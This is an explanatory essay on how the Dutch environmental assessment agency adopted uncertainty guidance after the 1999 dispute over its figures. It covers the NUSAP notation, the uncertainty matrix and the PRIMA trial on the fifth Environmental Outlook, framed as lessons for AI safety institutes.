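# Uncertainty guidance at the Netherlands environmental assessment agency: how it was adopted, and what an AI safety institute could learn from it

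## The Dutch agency, its reports and its terms for uncertainty

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency is a government research institute that reports on the condition of the Dutch environment, explores how it may change, and judges whether government policy will meet its targets. In 2003 it adopted the Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication, a set of checklists and instructions to help its staff find the weak points in their figures and tell readers about them. The immediate cause was a scandal in 1999, when a senior statistician publicly accused the institute of making its figures look more certain than they were. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI models or assess their risks for a government, also give officials findings that rest on incomplete evidence. They could learn from the Dutch agency, which has had more than twenty years to find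 out how much checklists help.

### One agency, three names

The agency began inside RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment. From 1984, RIVM had an explicit duty to collect environmental data, study the quality of the environment and inform the government (van Asselt, Langendonck and colleagues, *Uncertainty & RIVM’s Environmental Outlooks*, 2001). By the time of its *Informatiemanagement milieuverkenning in statu nascendi* (1991), RIVM also had the tasks of a "planning bureau" for the environment. Dutch planning bureaus are government institutes that, despite their name, analyse policy and its likely results rather than make plans. The CPB does this for the economy and the SCP for social and cultural affairs.

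The environmental planning bureau took the name Milieu- en Natuurplanbureau, or MNP, while it was still part of RIVM, so the 2003 guidance is labelled RIVM/MNP. It left RIVM on 1 January 2006 and moved to the environment ministry. The government's reasoning, printed in the official gazette, Staatsblad (2005), was that sustainable development has an economic, a social and an ecological side, and that the ecological side should have a bureau with the same standing as those for the other two. MNP had 208 full-time posts at the end of 2005. In May 2008 it merged with the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research and became PBL. In a self-evaluation, PBL (2022) reported about 230 full-time posts and a yearly budget of about €37 million. It belongs to the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management, but a 2012 protocol protects its independence, and it can start research without being asked.

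### Why its figures matter politically

The agency works mainly for the national government, but parliament, political parties, the European Commission's directorates, the United Nations and the OECD can also send it requests. The Council of Ministers discusses its yearly work programme, and before general elections the agency's civil servants have assessed the manifestos of the competing parties, as PBL (2017) noted in an earlier self-evaluation.

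Its regular reports have had consequences too. *Concern for Tomorrow*, which RIVM published in 1988, concluded that the environment was getting worse at every scale despite all efforts. Van Asselt and colleagues write that it shocked Dutch politicians, and it became the scientific basis of the first National Environmental Policy Plan a year later. The sequel, RIVM's *Nationale Milieuverkenning 2, 1990-2010*, reported that most pollutants had to come down by 80–90% by 2010 and that the measures announced up to mid-1991 would achieve 50–60%, a gap that would be hard for ministers to ignore. Members of parliament learned to ask for such numbers. When they asked in 2006 how many people in the Netherlands were breathing bad air, the minister answered, in a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that MNP was working out the figures.

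Both of those early reports belong to the Environmental Outlook (Milieuverkenning), a series on possible futures with a horizon of 20 to 30 years. The other series, the Environmental Balance (Milieubalans), covers current emissions and environmental quality and compares them with the policy in force. Its purpose, according to Kohsiek (1996) in *Achtergronden bij*, the background volume to the 1995 edition, was to make it possible to steer policy back on course. The environment minister had asked for a Balance every year and an Outlook every four years, according to RIVM's *Milieubalans en Milieuverkenning* (1994). The first five Outlooks actually appeared about every three years, the fifth in 2000. PBL later turned to a broader assessment of the human environment, which appears every two years.

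### Where a figure comes from

In its third Outlook, of 1994, RIVM expected that acid deposition on Dutch woodland could fall to about 2,400 acid equivalents per hectare by 2010. The target was 1,400. A figure like this comes from a chain of calculations. Economists at the CPB supply scenarios of economic growth. Analysts use these to derive energy use, traffic and manure production, and then emissions. One model accounts for the sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides that blow in from other countries, another calculates deposition, and a third can estimate the acid's effects on plants and soils.

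RIVM ran its own monitoring networks for air, soil, groundwater, manure and radiation, but got surface water data from the transport ministry and the water boards, and population and economic data from other institutes. It calibrated its models against measurements where these existed. Around 2000 it had some thirty models, none of which covered everything, so it used them "in cascades", as van Asselt and colleagues put it.

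*Uncertainty, assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge-base of complex environmental problems* (van der Sluijs, 2006) describes a well-known problem with numbers that pass from one discipline to another. The caveats tend to drop out, and the new users take the numbers at face value. Van der Sluijs, a researcher at Utrecht University, led the development of the guidance, and two tools for keeping the caveats attached became part of it.

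### NUSAP and the pedigree of a number

These tools are based on post-normal science, a school of thought that the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed from the 1980s on. It concerns problems where the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and a decision cannot wait. They argued that scientists working on such problems should stop promising one certain answer and should let a wider group than their peers review the quality of their evidence. One can use the tools without accepting the whole programme. Petersen (2006) takes roughly this view in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*, arguing that, whether or not science as a whole must change, those who advise on such problems have a duty to assess the uncertainties and report the ones that matter for policy.

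In 1990, Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a notation with five fields: Numeral, Unit, Spread, Assessment and Pedigree. Suppose an official estimates that a town's wood stoves emit 40 tonnes of soot a year.

The Numeral is 40. A Numeral can also be a rough figure such as "a million", which does not mean a value between 999,999 and 1,000,001. The Unit is tonnes a year, and it includes the date when that matters, as it does for sums of money. The Spread is the margin of error, here ±25%. An analyst can get it from statistics, from varying the inputs to see how much the result changes, or from asking experts. The Assessment is a judgement on the figure as a whole, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". The official would write "probably too low", because the town's list omits stoves that people put in without telling anyone.

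The Pedigree records how the number came about, as a row of scores from 0 (weak) to 4 (strong). The criteria differ with the kind of information. Funtowicz and Ravetz used these three in an early example, which van Asselt and colleagues reproduce:

| Score | Theory or model | Data | Acceptance by peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A well-established theory | Results of experiments | Complete |
| 3 | A model derived from theory | Field measurements or historical records | High |
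| 2 | A computational model | Values calculated from other data | Moderate |
| 1 | Statistical treatment of the data only | An educated guess | Low |
| 0 | Nothing beyond a definition | A guess with no basis | Absent |

The town's official multiplied the number of stoves by the hours they burn and by the soot per hour. This is a computational model, so the first score is 2. The burning hours were an educated guess, so the second score, for the data, is 1. Most specialists accept this method, so the third score is 3. The full entry reads 40 : tonnes a year : ±25% : probably too low : (2, 1, 3).

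Suppose the official in a second town of the same size used the same formula, but first had several hundred households log their burning hours for a winter, and also arrived at 40 tonnes, ±25%. The two towns would have the same dot and error bar on a graph, but the first estimate's pedigree is (2, 1, 3) and the second's is (2, 3, 3). The difference matters because the first town's error bar is itself partly guesswork, since an official who does not know how long people burn their stoves is badly placed to know how wrong the guess might be.

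Van der Sluijs treats spread and strength as independent properties and recommends looking at them together. A poorly founded input does little harm if the result hardly depends on it. A wide spread in an input with a strong pedigree may simply reflect real variation. The inputs to worry about have weak foundations and a large effect on the result, and an agency with a limited research budget would do well to start with those.

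The method has limits. Experts assign the scores, and a written description of each level only partly reduces the arbitrariness. A low score does not show whether a number is too high or too low, or by how much. Use of the Assessment field also varies. In the example that van Asselt and colleagues reproduce, on the value of Louisiana's fisheries, it is just the sum of the pedigree scores divided by the maximum. (The first town would get 6 out of 12, or 0.5.) Used this way, the Assessment adds nothing to the Pedigree and omits the judgement "probably too low". The same report, in 2001, did not resolve the harder problem of how to derive a pedigree for the end of a model chain from the pedigrees of its parts, which was important for an agency with thirty models in cascades.

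### The uncertainty matrix

NUSAP deals with one number at a time, whereas the uncertainty matrix is a table for a whole study. The matrix is meant to show where the important uncertainties are before anyone spends effort calculating them. Warren Walker and colleagues published the original scheme in 2003. *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties*, by Janssen, Petersen and colleagues, describes the extended version that went into the Dutch guidance.

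The rows are places where uncertainty can sit. In the stove study they might look like this:

| Row | Example from the stove study |
|---|---|
| Context | Whether smoke from garden fires belongs in the study |
| Expert judgement | The official's guess at the burning hours |
| Model: structure | The formula leaves out how dry the wood is |
| Model: implementation | A mistake in the spreadsheet |
| Model: parameters | Grams of soot per hour of burning |
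| Model: inputs | The number of cold evenings in the year |
| Data | The town's incomplete list of stoves |
| Outputs | The 40 tonnes |

The first group of columns gives the level of uncertainty, which is its place on a scale from certain knowledge to complete ignorance. Statistical uncertainty is the mildest of the three levels. A commuter who has timed the same bus ride for a year can give a range for how long tomorrow's ride will take and the odds of falling outside it. With scenario uncertainty, one can describe what might happen but has no good basis for odds. A family that wonders what it will cost to heat its house in 2040 can work out the bill for cheap gas, expensive gas or a heat pump, but can't say how likely each case is. Recognised ignorance is the most severe level. Someone who buys a second-hand car without any service history knows that something may be wrong with it, but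 can neither list the possible faults with confidence nor say how likely they are.

The next two columns concern the nature of the uncertainty, which may come from a lack of knowledge or from variability in the world itself. The town does not know how many unregistered stoves it has, but an inspector could count them. The number of cold evenings next winter is uncertain because the weather varies. The distinction affects what an agency should do, since research can in principle reduce the first kind. But the two kinds overlap, because variability is itself one of the reasons why knowledge is incomplete, as Van Asselt and colleagues point out. Van der Sluijs also warns that more research often uncovers unforeseen complications.

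The Dutch added two more columns, each with a simple scale of minus, zero and plus. One is for the strength of the knowledge base, meaning how well the data, methods and arguments support the analysts' conclusions. A pedigree analysis can supply this entry. The other is for the role of values in the analysts' choices. In the third Outlook, for example, RIVM expected proposed policy to reduce the share of the population with serious nuisance from road traffic noise to 10–15% by 2000, while the number with some nuisance would fall less sharply. Both statements could be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would get a more favourable impression, and measurement can't settle which of the two belongs in the summary.

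The matrix sorts uncertainties but does not measure them. One uncertainty can appear in several cells, and where it goes is a matter of opinion. Van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own matrix in *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (2008). The matrix is probably most useful for reminding analysts of uncertainties they habitually overlook. They tend to study the ones they have software for, which are mostly statistical uncertainties in parameters and inputs. When van Asselt and colleagues listed the available methods in 2001, they wrote "no methods" next to uncertainty about the structure of a model. The matrix at least makes this gap visible by including a row for structure.

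### Issued guidance and used guidance

The agency issued its guidance in 2003 and made it a formal part of its quality assurance system. Analysts could still have left the checklist unopened, or used it without changing a sentence in an Environmental Balance. Uptake, as distinct from formal adoption, is the degree to which guidance changes what staff do and what they write in reports.

In a paper published in conference proceedings in 2005, Janssen and colleagues reported that the guidance had a formal place in the agency's quality system, but that the agency was only starting to implement it. They thought success would depend on training and the commitment of senior management. In 2008 van der Sluijs and colleagues wrote that projects were increasingly using the guidance, though not all used it fully, and that the agency's reports now communicated uncertainty better. The same five people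 wrote both papers, and all five had helped write the guidance. Their admission that use was incomplete is therefore easier to accept than their judgement that the reports had improved, which needs independent support.

The design of the guidance makes uptake hard to establish. It deliberately lets users decide how far to go rather than setting a protocol. Its layers range from a mini-checklist, which Janssen and colleagues compare to a back-of-the-envelope calculation, to a long questionnaire for deeper analysis. This flexibility was a response to staff who had found an early draft too comprehensive to apply in every case. But it also lets a team complete the shortest list and comply with the quality system without changing its report. Completed checklists are therefore weak evidence of uptake. Better evidence has to come from the wording of the reports and from the people who write and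 read them.

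## The 1999 dispute over the reliability of RIVM's environmental figures

On 20 January 1999 the national newspaper Trouw published an opinion article by Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, along with an interview. The front-page headline was "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". Petersen writes that De Kwaadsteniet had tried for years to convince his superiors that the environmental branch relied too heavily on computer simulation before he took the complaint to the public.

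### The charge

The headline was about honesty, but the narrower technical charge was that RIVM presented figures in its yearly Environmental Balance as more accurate than the data allowed. Too many of the figures came from models whose results nobody had rigorously compared with measurements, mostly because detailed enough measurements did not exist.

De Kwaadsteniet blamed the appeal of simulation, which is fast, clear and internally consistent. That consistency can mislead, because figures from one chain of models rest on the same assumptions and would agree with each other even if one of those assumptions were wrong. He called it dangerous to live in such an "imaginary world". He argued that RIVM should spend more time and energy testing its models against existing and new observations, and he expected that this would also make it more careful in what it told policy makers.

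RIVM suspended him at once. In its official reaction, it said that a significant part of its environmental research budget went to observations, that it gave no policy recommendations when the uncertainties were too large, and that it had not left uncertainties out of the Balance on purpose. It also promised to publish information about uncertainties in the next editions. Most of this did not answer the criticism, because an institute can spend a great deal on measuring and still print model results that nobody has checked, and a figure without its margin misleads readers whether or not anyone intended it. By promising to include the information in future, RIVM came close to conceding that the margins had been missing.

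### Measuring more, or living with uncertainty

The affair stayed in the newspapers and on radio and television for the rest of the year. Van Asselt and colleagues sort the reactions into two camps. One held that "measuring is knowing" and wanted more measurements and better statistics. The other held that some uncertainty is inherent in advice on complex problems, at RIVM as at any similar institute, and that scientists, advisers and politicians would have to find new ways of dealing with it. (Van Asselt had argued in Trouw for the second camp, so this is a participant's map of the debate.)

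The best argument for measuring is that it can expose an error shared by a whole chain of models. For example, RIVM later showed a graph comparing measured ammonia concentrations in the air from 1984 to 1997 with two model calculations, one using the standard emissions and one using extra emissions added as a correction. Without the measurements, RIVM would have had little reason to correct anything. The environment minister, Jan Pronk, gave those who favoured measuring some support when he told parliament that RIVM was free to choose between calculating and measuring, but that he had too little money, so it would tend to calculate a little more and measure a little less.

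Some critics also wanted RIVM to face competition. The economist Eduard Bomhoff argued for this on public radio, in Argos' *Betrouwbaarheid beleidsonderbouwend onderzoek*, a programme on the reliability of research for policy. Bomhoff ran Nyfer, a research bureau that worked in the same fields as RIVM and would have been one of the competitors. The programme makers also recalled that another researcher had called a Nyfer report on a planned freight railway an extreme example of dubious research. Rival bureaus also have to please clients, so competition alone would not necessarily have made research more reliable.

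Klaas van Egmond, RIVM's director for the environment, defended the use of models, which he described as "condensed knowledge". A measuring station can show how much of a pollutant is in the air, but it takes a model to work out which sources it came from and what damage it will do. He also argued that politicians could not wait for complete knowledge. They had to decide now whether to act on climate change, though research would need many more years to reach anything like the final truth.

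He later distinguished three kinds of problem. For air and water, comparing a model with measurements works well because the changing weather provides many independent tests. For the ozone layer, theory came first and measurements confirmed it later. For the warming effect of carbon dioxide, scientists could calculate the result but not yet measure it. De Kwaadsteniet's remedy was available for air and water, and cost was the main excuse for not using it there. More measuring stations in the Netherlands would not have settled the question of carbon dioxide's warming effect in 1999.

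But the second camp's argument counts only against his remedy, not against his complaint about excessive accuracy. If some uncertainty can't be removed, an institute has all the more reason to report it next to the figure.

### The motion of 9 March

The affair reached parliament within days. After a committee meeting on 11 February, the lower house held a full debate on 9 March. By then its members had two new documents, one of which was RIVM's published reply, "Measurements, calculations and uncertainty". This was a report on RIVM's research methods, and RIVM also wrote an addendum to it. Klein Molekamp, a member for the liberal VVD, said the report gave a very clear view of the margins in different environmental fields.

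The other document came from RIVM's supervisory committee, a group of scientists legally required to monitor the quality of its work. The committee thought RIVM could improve its methods on several points and, according to the record of the Tweede Kamer, recommended that it evaluate its measuring programmes, present its uncertainties and arrange some form of "external codification", a term that nobody in the debate explained. The committee had written such reports before but had not published them.

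Klein Molekamp and members of five other parties then tabled motion 26200-XI no. 52. They wanted each yearly Environmental Balance to come with either an independent environmental auditor's statement or a public letter from the supervisory committee. The letter would have to discuss the quality of the figures, specifically the research methods, the testing of the model and the reliability margins. The sponsors could cite RIVM's own reply, which had called an auditor's statement a possibly suitable instrument. The Christian Democrat Eisses-Timmerman read out that passage, on page 17, which concerned the quality and rising cost of large basic data sets rather than the Balance as a whole.

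Pronk had reservations about both options but did not advise the house to reject the motion. The committee oversaw RIVM but was not separate from it, so he doubted that its letter would count as independent. Feenstra, of the Labour party, replied that the sponsors had chosen the committee because the law already made it responsible for guarding quality, not because it was independent. Pronk also wondered whether the committee could examine all the methods, models and margins in detail every year.

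Pronk liked the auditor's statement even less. He said RIVM was already the government's environmental auditor, because it judged the effects of government policy. In his view, the house was asking for an audit of an audit, and one could go on like that forever. Klein Molekamp answered that RIVM was an adviser and that an auditor checks whether someone else's accounts are in order. Pronk objected that an adviser may tell clients what they want to hear, whereas he needed RIVM to be independent.

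Klein Molekamp had the stronger argument. Pronk was right that checking has to stop somewhere, but RIVM's role in checking the government does not mean that anyone has checked RIVM. Pronk's own experience supported Klein Molekamp's point. The previous October, he had distrusted a set of figures on Schiphol airport, without being able to say why, and had asked for an independent auditor's statement before he would send them to parliament. The statement led to further discussion of the figures, and he told the house that his intuition had been correct. He wanted to keep such checks for cases where someone had doubts, because he thought a fixed procedure would turn into routine. But people may have no reason to doubt an overconfident figure, so it could go unchecked.

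The house passed the motion unanimously, as the voting record of the Tweede Kamer (1999) shows. Pronk reported the first results in a letter to the house on 19 April, the Ministerie van VROM's *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (1999). The committee's chair had promised to set out in writing how the committee could carry out the motion, and RIVM's directors had promised in writing to follow its recommendations. Pronk said he would urge RIVM to state the reliability margins in the Balance. The letter contains no decision on what would accompany the next Balance. Petersen reports that Pronk also granted RIVM extra funds for monitoring in return for more regular external reviews and better communication of uncertainty.

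### What happened to de Kwaadsteniet

De Kwaadsteniet went to court over his suspension. Van Asselt and colleagues' list of press reports includes one from De Volkskrant on 25 February that a judge had found in his favour, and one from Trouw a day later that RIVM was punishing him after all. In the debate of 9 March, the Socialist member Poppe said that the court had ordered RIVM to take De Kwaadsteniet back, and that RIVM had offered him a different post with a contract that bound him to silence.

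Nobody in the chamber contradicted this, though Poppe openly supported him. Pronk declined to discuss the employment dispute because the health ministry was responsible for RIVM's personnel matters. He said he had spoken with de Kwaadsteniet only about the statistical criticism, and had found the conversation very useful and learned something from it. He promised to tell the house more in confidence. It is unclear from the debate and the April letter whether de Kwaadsteniet accepted the new post and its conditions.

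His treatment made the dispute about whistleblowers as well as statistics. Feenstra asked for legal protection for people in companies and government who speak out from professional integrity. Ter Veer, of the liberal democratic party D66, said everyone now knew the meaning of *klokkenluider*, the Dutch word for whistleblower. Ter Veer also thought it clearly undesirable for an institute that exists to provide clarity to allow only its director's answer.

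Poppe's own motion, no. 53, went further. It called for a committee of independent scientists that could examine any policy research on its own initiative, and for standard conditions in research contracts that would let outsiders check the work. Pronk sympathised but said that this concerned several other ministries, and Poppe agreed to shelve the motion. By April, Pronk had passed the question of protection to the interior minister, and RIVM had agreed to appoint a confidential adviser for its staff. Uneasy employees would have someone to talk to, but this was much less than the protection Feenstra had asked for.

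### The outside reviewers

RIVM had planned an international review of its environmental research for 2000. Before that, in 1999, it had outside scientists review the main models behind the Balance, and it discussed the results at a public symposium on 7 October. Eggink (2000) recorded the symposium in *Milieubalans in Evenwicht*.

Van Egmond, the director whose work was under review, reported that the reviewers generally considered the models good enough for analysing trends and for testing whether policy met its targets. But they found that many of the margins rested heavily on expert judgement, and said RIVM should document how it arrived at them so that others could check them. They also saw room for improvement on a number of points. Wim Turkenburg of Utrecht University, who had reviewed the carbon dioxide figures, told the meeting much the same about those. On this evidence RIVM had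 not been deceiving anyone about the broad trends, but De Kwaadsteniet was closer to being right about the margins, which were partly opinions that outsiders had no good way to test.

Turkenburg's case shows why it matters what a figure is for. RIVM put the uncertainty in a year's total carbon dioxide emissions at 3%, and Turkenburg suspected that it was larger. The Kyoto climate targets required an accuracy of about 1% in the trend. A trend can be more accurate than the yearly totals because many errors recur every year and largely cancel out when one year is compared with another. Even so, RIVM's speaker acknowledged that the uncertainties were too large to say that emissions had stabilised in 1998.

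In the session on acid deposition, researchers said the figures lacked a 95% confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true value 95 times out of 100. RIVM replied that the subject was often too complex for such a sharp boundary. It instead combined statistical analysis, comparison with independent data and expert judgement. The environment ministry's officials were not much troubled, because deposition in parts of the country was more than five times the target and the exact figure made no difference to policy. That is a fair argument for reducing deposition, but it is less helpful to a minister who has to divide the effort between farmers and motorists, since the estimates for ammonia, which comes largely from farming, were much weaker than those for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

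The problem at Schiphol was different, because the law required calculations of aircraft noise to leave out anything below 65 decibels. As airlines bought quieter aircraft, more flights dropped out of the calculation, although people on the ground could still hear them. A 1996 survey had found more serious nuisance than the official measure implied. A margin around the official figure would not have helped, because the figure left out part of the noise by design. Experts also had yet to agree on which of two models to use for where an aircraft might crash. One gave a cigar-shaped risk area and the other an onion-shaped one, and the two areas contained different numbers of homes.

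Some of the weaknesses lay outside RIVM. RIVM (1999) lists fourteen other institutes as contributors to the 1999 Balance. Spiertz of Wageningen, who reviewed the nitrate figures, found that RIVM had only limited insight into the quality of the data that others supplied. Spiertz also wanted RIVM to state its critical model assumptions more openly.

### Margins that readers could use

In that year's Balance, RIVM had already set developments against a longer period, worded its conclusions more carefully, selected its figures and tables more critically and added text boxes on uncertainty. Cuijpers, who represented the farmers' organisation LTO at the symposium, was pleased with the treatment of manure but puzzled by the boxes, and wondered whether an uncertainty of 10% was good or bad. De Graeff, who ran a regional water authority, said the summary should also give the uncertainties, because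 that was what administrators read. Others feared that too much about uncertainty would make the Balance unreadable.

Van Houwelingen, a professor of medical statistics at Leiden, thought that modern methods could do more for environmental data than many people assumed, provided that RIVM knew how uncertain its basic figures were. But he warned against treating statistics as a watchdog for quality. He thought "blind guide dog" was a better description, and that bringing in statisticians would not be enough to solve the problem.

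Parliament had asked only for figures that someone had checked, with their margins. Neither motion called for classifying uncertainties by kind, an idea that came from specialists. Turkenburg wanted RIVM to use consistent terms and to separate systematic from random errors, and the symposium's closing panel broadly agreed that RIVM should distinguish the different sorts of uncertainty. RIVM had been paying for a university project on the subject since 1997, and its 2003 guidance would go well beyond what the motion required. The Schiphol figures suggest why margins alone would not have been enough, since an error bar could not show that the law left the quieter aircraft out of the sum.

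## The trial on the fifth Environmental Outlook, 1997 to 2001

RIVM had studied uncertainty for a decade before the scandal. It held a workshop on the subject in the late 1980s, and *Gevoeligheidsanalyse en onzekerheidsanalyse* ("Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty analysis"; Janssen, Slob and Rotmans, 1990) gave its modellers an inventory of methods. Sensitivity analysis shows how much a model's result changes when an input changes, and uncertainty analysis shows how uncertain the result is, given the uncertainty in the inputs. Janssen and colleagues considered both indispensable for building and using models reliably. In the early 1990s RIVM also developed UNCSAM, a program for Monte Carlo analysis, which runs a model many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges.

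Little of this reached the Environmental Outlooks. Since 1997 RIVM had been funding a project at Maastricht University that used the Outlooks as a case study. After the scandal, the project grew into a trial on the fifth Outlook while that report was being produced. Van Asselt and colleagues documented both the case study and the trial in 2001. Marjolein van Asselt had developed the approach being tested, and three of her six co-authors worked at RIVM, so this is a participants' account, though a fairly frank one.

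### Twelve conclusions and their evidence

They began by looking back at the first four Outlooks. They took six conclusions, more or less at random, from each of the summaries of the third and fourth, and tried to trace each conclusion to its evidence, following it through the main text and background documents and, if necessary, into other institutes' reports. They called a conclusion strong if they found solid evidence that a reader could in principle check, and weak if they found no evidence or evidence that did not support it. Eight of the twelve conclusions were weak.

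One of the eight was the third Outlook's forecast for acid deposition on woodland. RIVM repeated the number in a later chapter but cited no document that explained it. For carbon dioxide, the summary gave a rise of 5–10% in one economic scenario and 5% in the other, while the background report gave 4.3% and 2.7%. That report had come out under a different title from the one in the reference list, and van Asselt and colleagues at first thought nobody had finished it.

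RIVM had cited the wrong CPB report for economic growth. The right one contained the growth rates but did not explain how the CPB had arrived at them. This was a more serious weakness, because RIVM derived many of its other forecasts from economic growth. RIVM could have asked the CPB analysts who had worked on the Outlook.

The forecast of serious nuisance from road noise did much better. A background document on traffic set out each step of the calculation, with its assumptions and sources.

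A weak conclusion could still be correct, and its evidence may have existed at RIVM. Twelve is also a small sample, and RIVM (2001) called the document analyses selective in its own summary of the project. But an outsider checking a forecast would have had the same trouble finding the evidence as these researchers did, and would probably have spent less time looking for it.

### Words and margins

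The researchers also counted "uncertain" and related words in the summaries, and found one in the first Outlook, five in the second, eleven in the third and none in the fourth. In the sections on population and local air pollution, they counted a wider range of expressions, such as "approximately" and "it is expected", which averaged 2.9, 3.4, 11 and 2.7 per page in the four editions respectively. The third Outlook's average is high partly because its sections were short, with 19 expressions in less than two pages, compared with 27 in almost eight pages in the second. Still, the state of knowledge is very unlikely to have worsened and then improved that much between editions. Van Asselt and colleagues concluded that the wording depended on who was writing.

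They then compared the forecasts on ten issues by measuring the distance between the scenarios in each Outlook. The first two Outlooks used a single economic scenario, so the distance was zero. The third used two scenarios and the fourth used three, and the distance was larger in the fourth on all ten issues. It grew by 13% for carbon dioxide emissions and 22% for energy consumption, doubled for transport volume, and nearly quadrupled for aircraft noise. For livestock, ammonia and methane, the scenarios in the third Outlook had not differed.

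RIVM did not explain these increases. An extra scenario tends to widen a range, so the increases do not necessarily mean that RIVM knew less than before. But the results seemed at odds with the word counts. The summary of the fourth Outlook gave a range of 140% to 300% for the growth of aviation but never mentioned uncertainty.

Even these wide ranges omitted some plausible futures. The CPB assumed that economic growth pays for cleaner technology, so its high-growth scenarios always had more clean technology than its low-growth ones. Growth raises emissions and clean technology lowers them, so the two partly cancelled out and the range of emissions was narrower. No scenario had fast growth whose proceeds the economy's owners spent on themselves instead of on clean technology, or slow growth with people living more frugally and using clean technology widely.

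RIVM staff confirmed much of this. Managers said that nobody had done a systematic sensitivity analysis of the whole cascade of models. They had assumed that uncertainty about society was larger than uncertainty about the environment, so the scenarios already covered the largest uncertainties. Of 15 analysts who filled in a questionnaire, two thought that earlier teams had dealt adequately with uncertainty while making the Outlooks, and none thought that enough of that work had made it into the published reports.

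Van Asselt and colleagues concluded that RIVM had not handled uncertainty systematically in any of the four Outlooks, and that this made RIVM vulnerable even to critics who were wrong. They thought this explained how the 1999 affair could happen and last so long. Their explanation is plausible, but De Kwaadsteniet had mainly attacked the Environmental Balance, which they did not examine.

### A list of sources of uncertainty

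To help analysts notice more kinds of uncertainty, van Asselt had drawn up a list of its sources. The version that RIVM's staff used in the trial had eleven, five due to variability and six due to lack of knowledge. The examples come from the Outlooks, mostly the third and fourth:

| Source | Due to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural randomness | Variability | The number of days with summer smog in 2020 |
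| Value diversity | Variability | How heavily to count costs that fall in the future |
| Behavioural variability | Variability | Whether farmers will buy manure from other farmers |
| Societal randomness | Variability | Social developments more than a decade ahead |
| Technological surprise | Variability | Whether lorries will meet a later stage of emission limits |
| Inexactness | Lack of knowledge | A rise in phosphate emissions of "circa 20%" |
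| Lack of observations | Lack of knowledge | Polluted sites, of which no complete list existed |
| Practically immeasurable | Lack of knowledge | How much each component of fine dust harms health |
| Conflicting evidence | Lack of knowledge | A clean-up bill of 50 billion guilders that newer data put higher |
| Ignorance | Lack of knowledge | The mechanism by which fine dust does its harm |
| Indeterminacy | Lack of knowledge | The course of world trade and European unification |

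The sources of uncertainty that come from lack of knowledge range roughly from mild to severe. An analyst can usually estimate a margin of error for an inexact figure, but not for an effect that nobody has thought of. In the final version, van Asselt split ignorance into what science may yet discover and what it never can. The uncertainty matrix uses the same division between variability and lack of knowledge, and PBL cites the list in the glossary of its online guidance.

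The researchers found an example in the Outlooks of every source of uncertainty on the list, and no uncertainty that fell outside it. That is a fairly easy test for such broad categories. It is harder to decide where an uncertainty belongs, as the two entries on fine dust suggest. For one of these, the researchers relied on a RIVM manager's advice. The list was more useful for showing what the standard methods missed. When the researchers matched it against the methods of uncertainty analysis then in use, they found none for value diversity or technological surprise.

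### Working through three worldviews

Van Asselt's approach to such uncertainties was PRIMA, short for "Pluralistic fRamework for Integrated uncertainty Management and risk Analysis". Its main idea is that when the evidence allows several reasonable interpretations, analysts should work through the problem under each one and look for conclusions that hold under all of them.

They start by defining the problem and choosing a set of worldviews. Next they list the important uncertainties and decide how someone with each worldview would interpret them. They build scenarios from these interpretations and compare how risky each policy looks across the scenarios. Finally, they check whether they have overlooked any uncertainty that their conclusions depend on.

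The worldviews in the RIVM trial came from Cultural Theory, which links people's views of risk to their social attitudes. The "controllist" trusts rules and authoritative institutes and dislikes sudden change. The "market optimist" thinks that nature is resilient and that technology and free markets will solve most problems. The "environmental worrywart" thinks that nature is fragile and that preventing damage is better than repairing it.

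Each worldview combines a belief about how the world works with a preferred way of managing it. PRIMA separates the two and recombines them. The result is a "utopia" if the policy suits the world and a "dystopia" if it does not. One RIVM manager's example of a dystopia was a policy that relies on people's goodwill in a world where the pessimist is right and farmers never co-operate. A policy is robust if it avoids very bad results even when it does not suit the world.

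An earlier exercise with a global model called TARGETS shows that the method can reveal combinations of carbon dioxide and warming that standard climate scenarios missed. Those scenarios paired higher concentrations of carbon dioxide with more warming. In the worrywart's utopia, the temperature rises by about 3.5°C by the end of the 21st century although the concentration stays relatively low, because natural feedbacks strongly amplify the warming. In the market optimist's utopia, the concentration reaches about twice its present level but the temperature rises by only about 1°C, because feedbacks dampen the warming.

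The conclusions are robust only for the chosen worldviews, so a policy that does well in three stereotyped worlds may fail in another. The method also takes a lot of time. Applying it fully would have meant building an Outlook from several perspectives, with different versions of the models, and the fifth Outlook was already well under way. RIVM therefore tried out parts of PRIMA where they fit.

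### Managers and analysts try it out

The trial began with a focus group discussion among managers. Six of the ten people invited came. The fifth Outlook's project leader, Leon Braat, and the person responsible for its scenarios were absent. The six agreed that RIVM had never had an explicit strategy for uncertainty, and after some debate most of them thought the three worldviews were worth trying. They had the most trouble with the controllist. One participant called it "a strange figure" and felt little kinship with it.

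The analysts recognised the type more easily. Eighteen of them attended a half-day workshop in June 1999 and generally agreed that RIVM's practice at the time was controllist.

They started by writing down uncertainties that mattered for the fifth Outlook, one per sticky note, with the source on the back and a range if they could give one. This produced 99 notes. Many concerned variability or deep gaps in knowledge, whereas the earlier Outlooks had mostly acknowledged inaccurate measurements and calculations. But a good number were very general, and van Asselt and colleagues thought the list needed a second check before anyone relied on it.

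The analysts then split into three groups, each of which interpreted the uncertainties from a different worldview. The controllist group assumed that policy would be 100% effective and that technology would change gradually. The market optimists took no interest in climate change unless it threatened severe economic losses. They wanted an Outlook for the whole of north-west Europe that also covered what companies were doing for the environment. The worrywarts would use the top of every uncertainty range to be safe. In this role, the analysts also suspected RIVM of wording its figures too cautiously because of the government's arrangements with business. Newspapers had been making the opposite criticism for five months, accusing RIVM of overconfidence.

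The exercise revealed three assumptions in the Outlook that critics could be expected to challenge: that society would remain stable, that policies would work completely and that technology would develop gradually. Afterwards, two-thirds of the respondents said the workshop had helped them think more systematically about uncertainty, and half said it had changed their thinking. Some found the approach too vague to apply. One called it only half the answer, saying that the public distrusted science, that neither the public nor the media could read figures, and that a map of the uncertainties would not change this.

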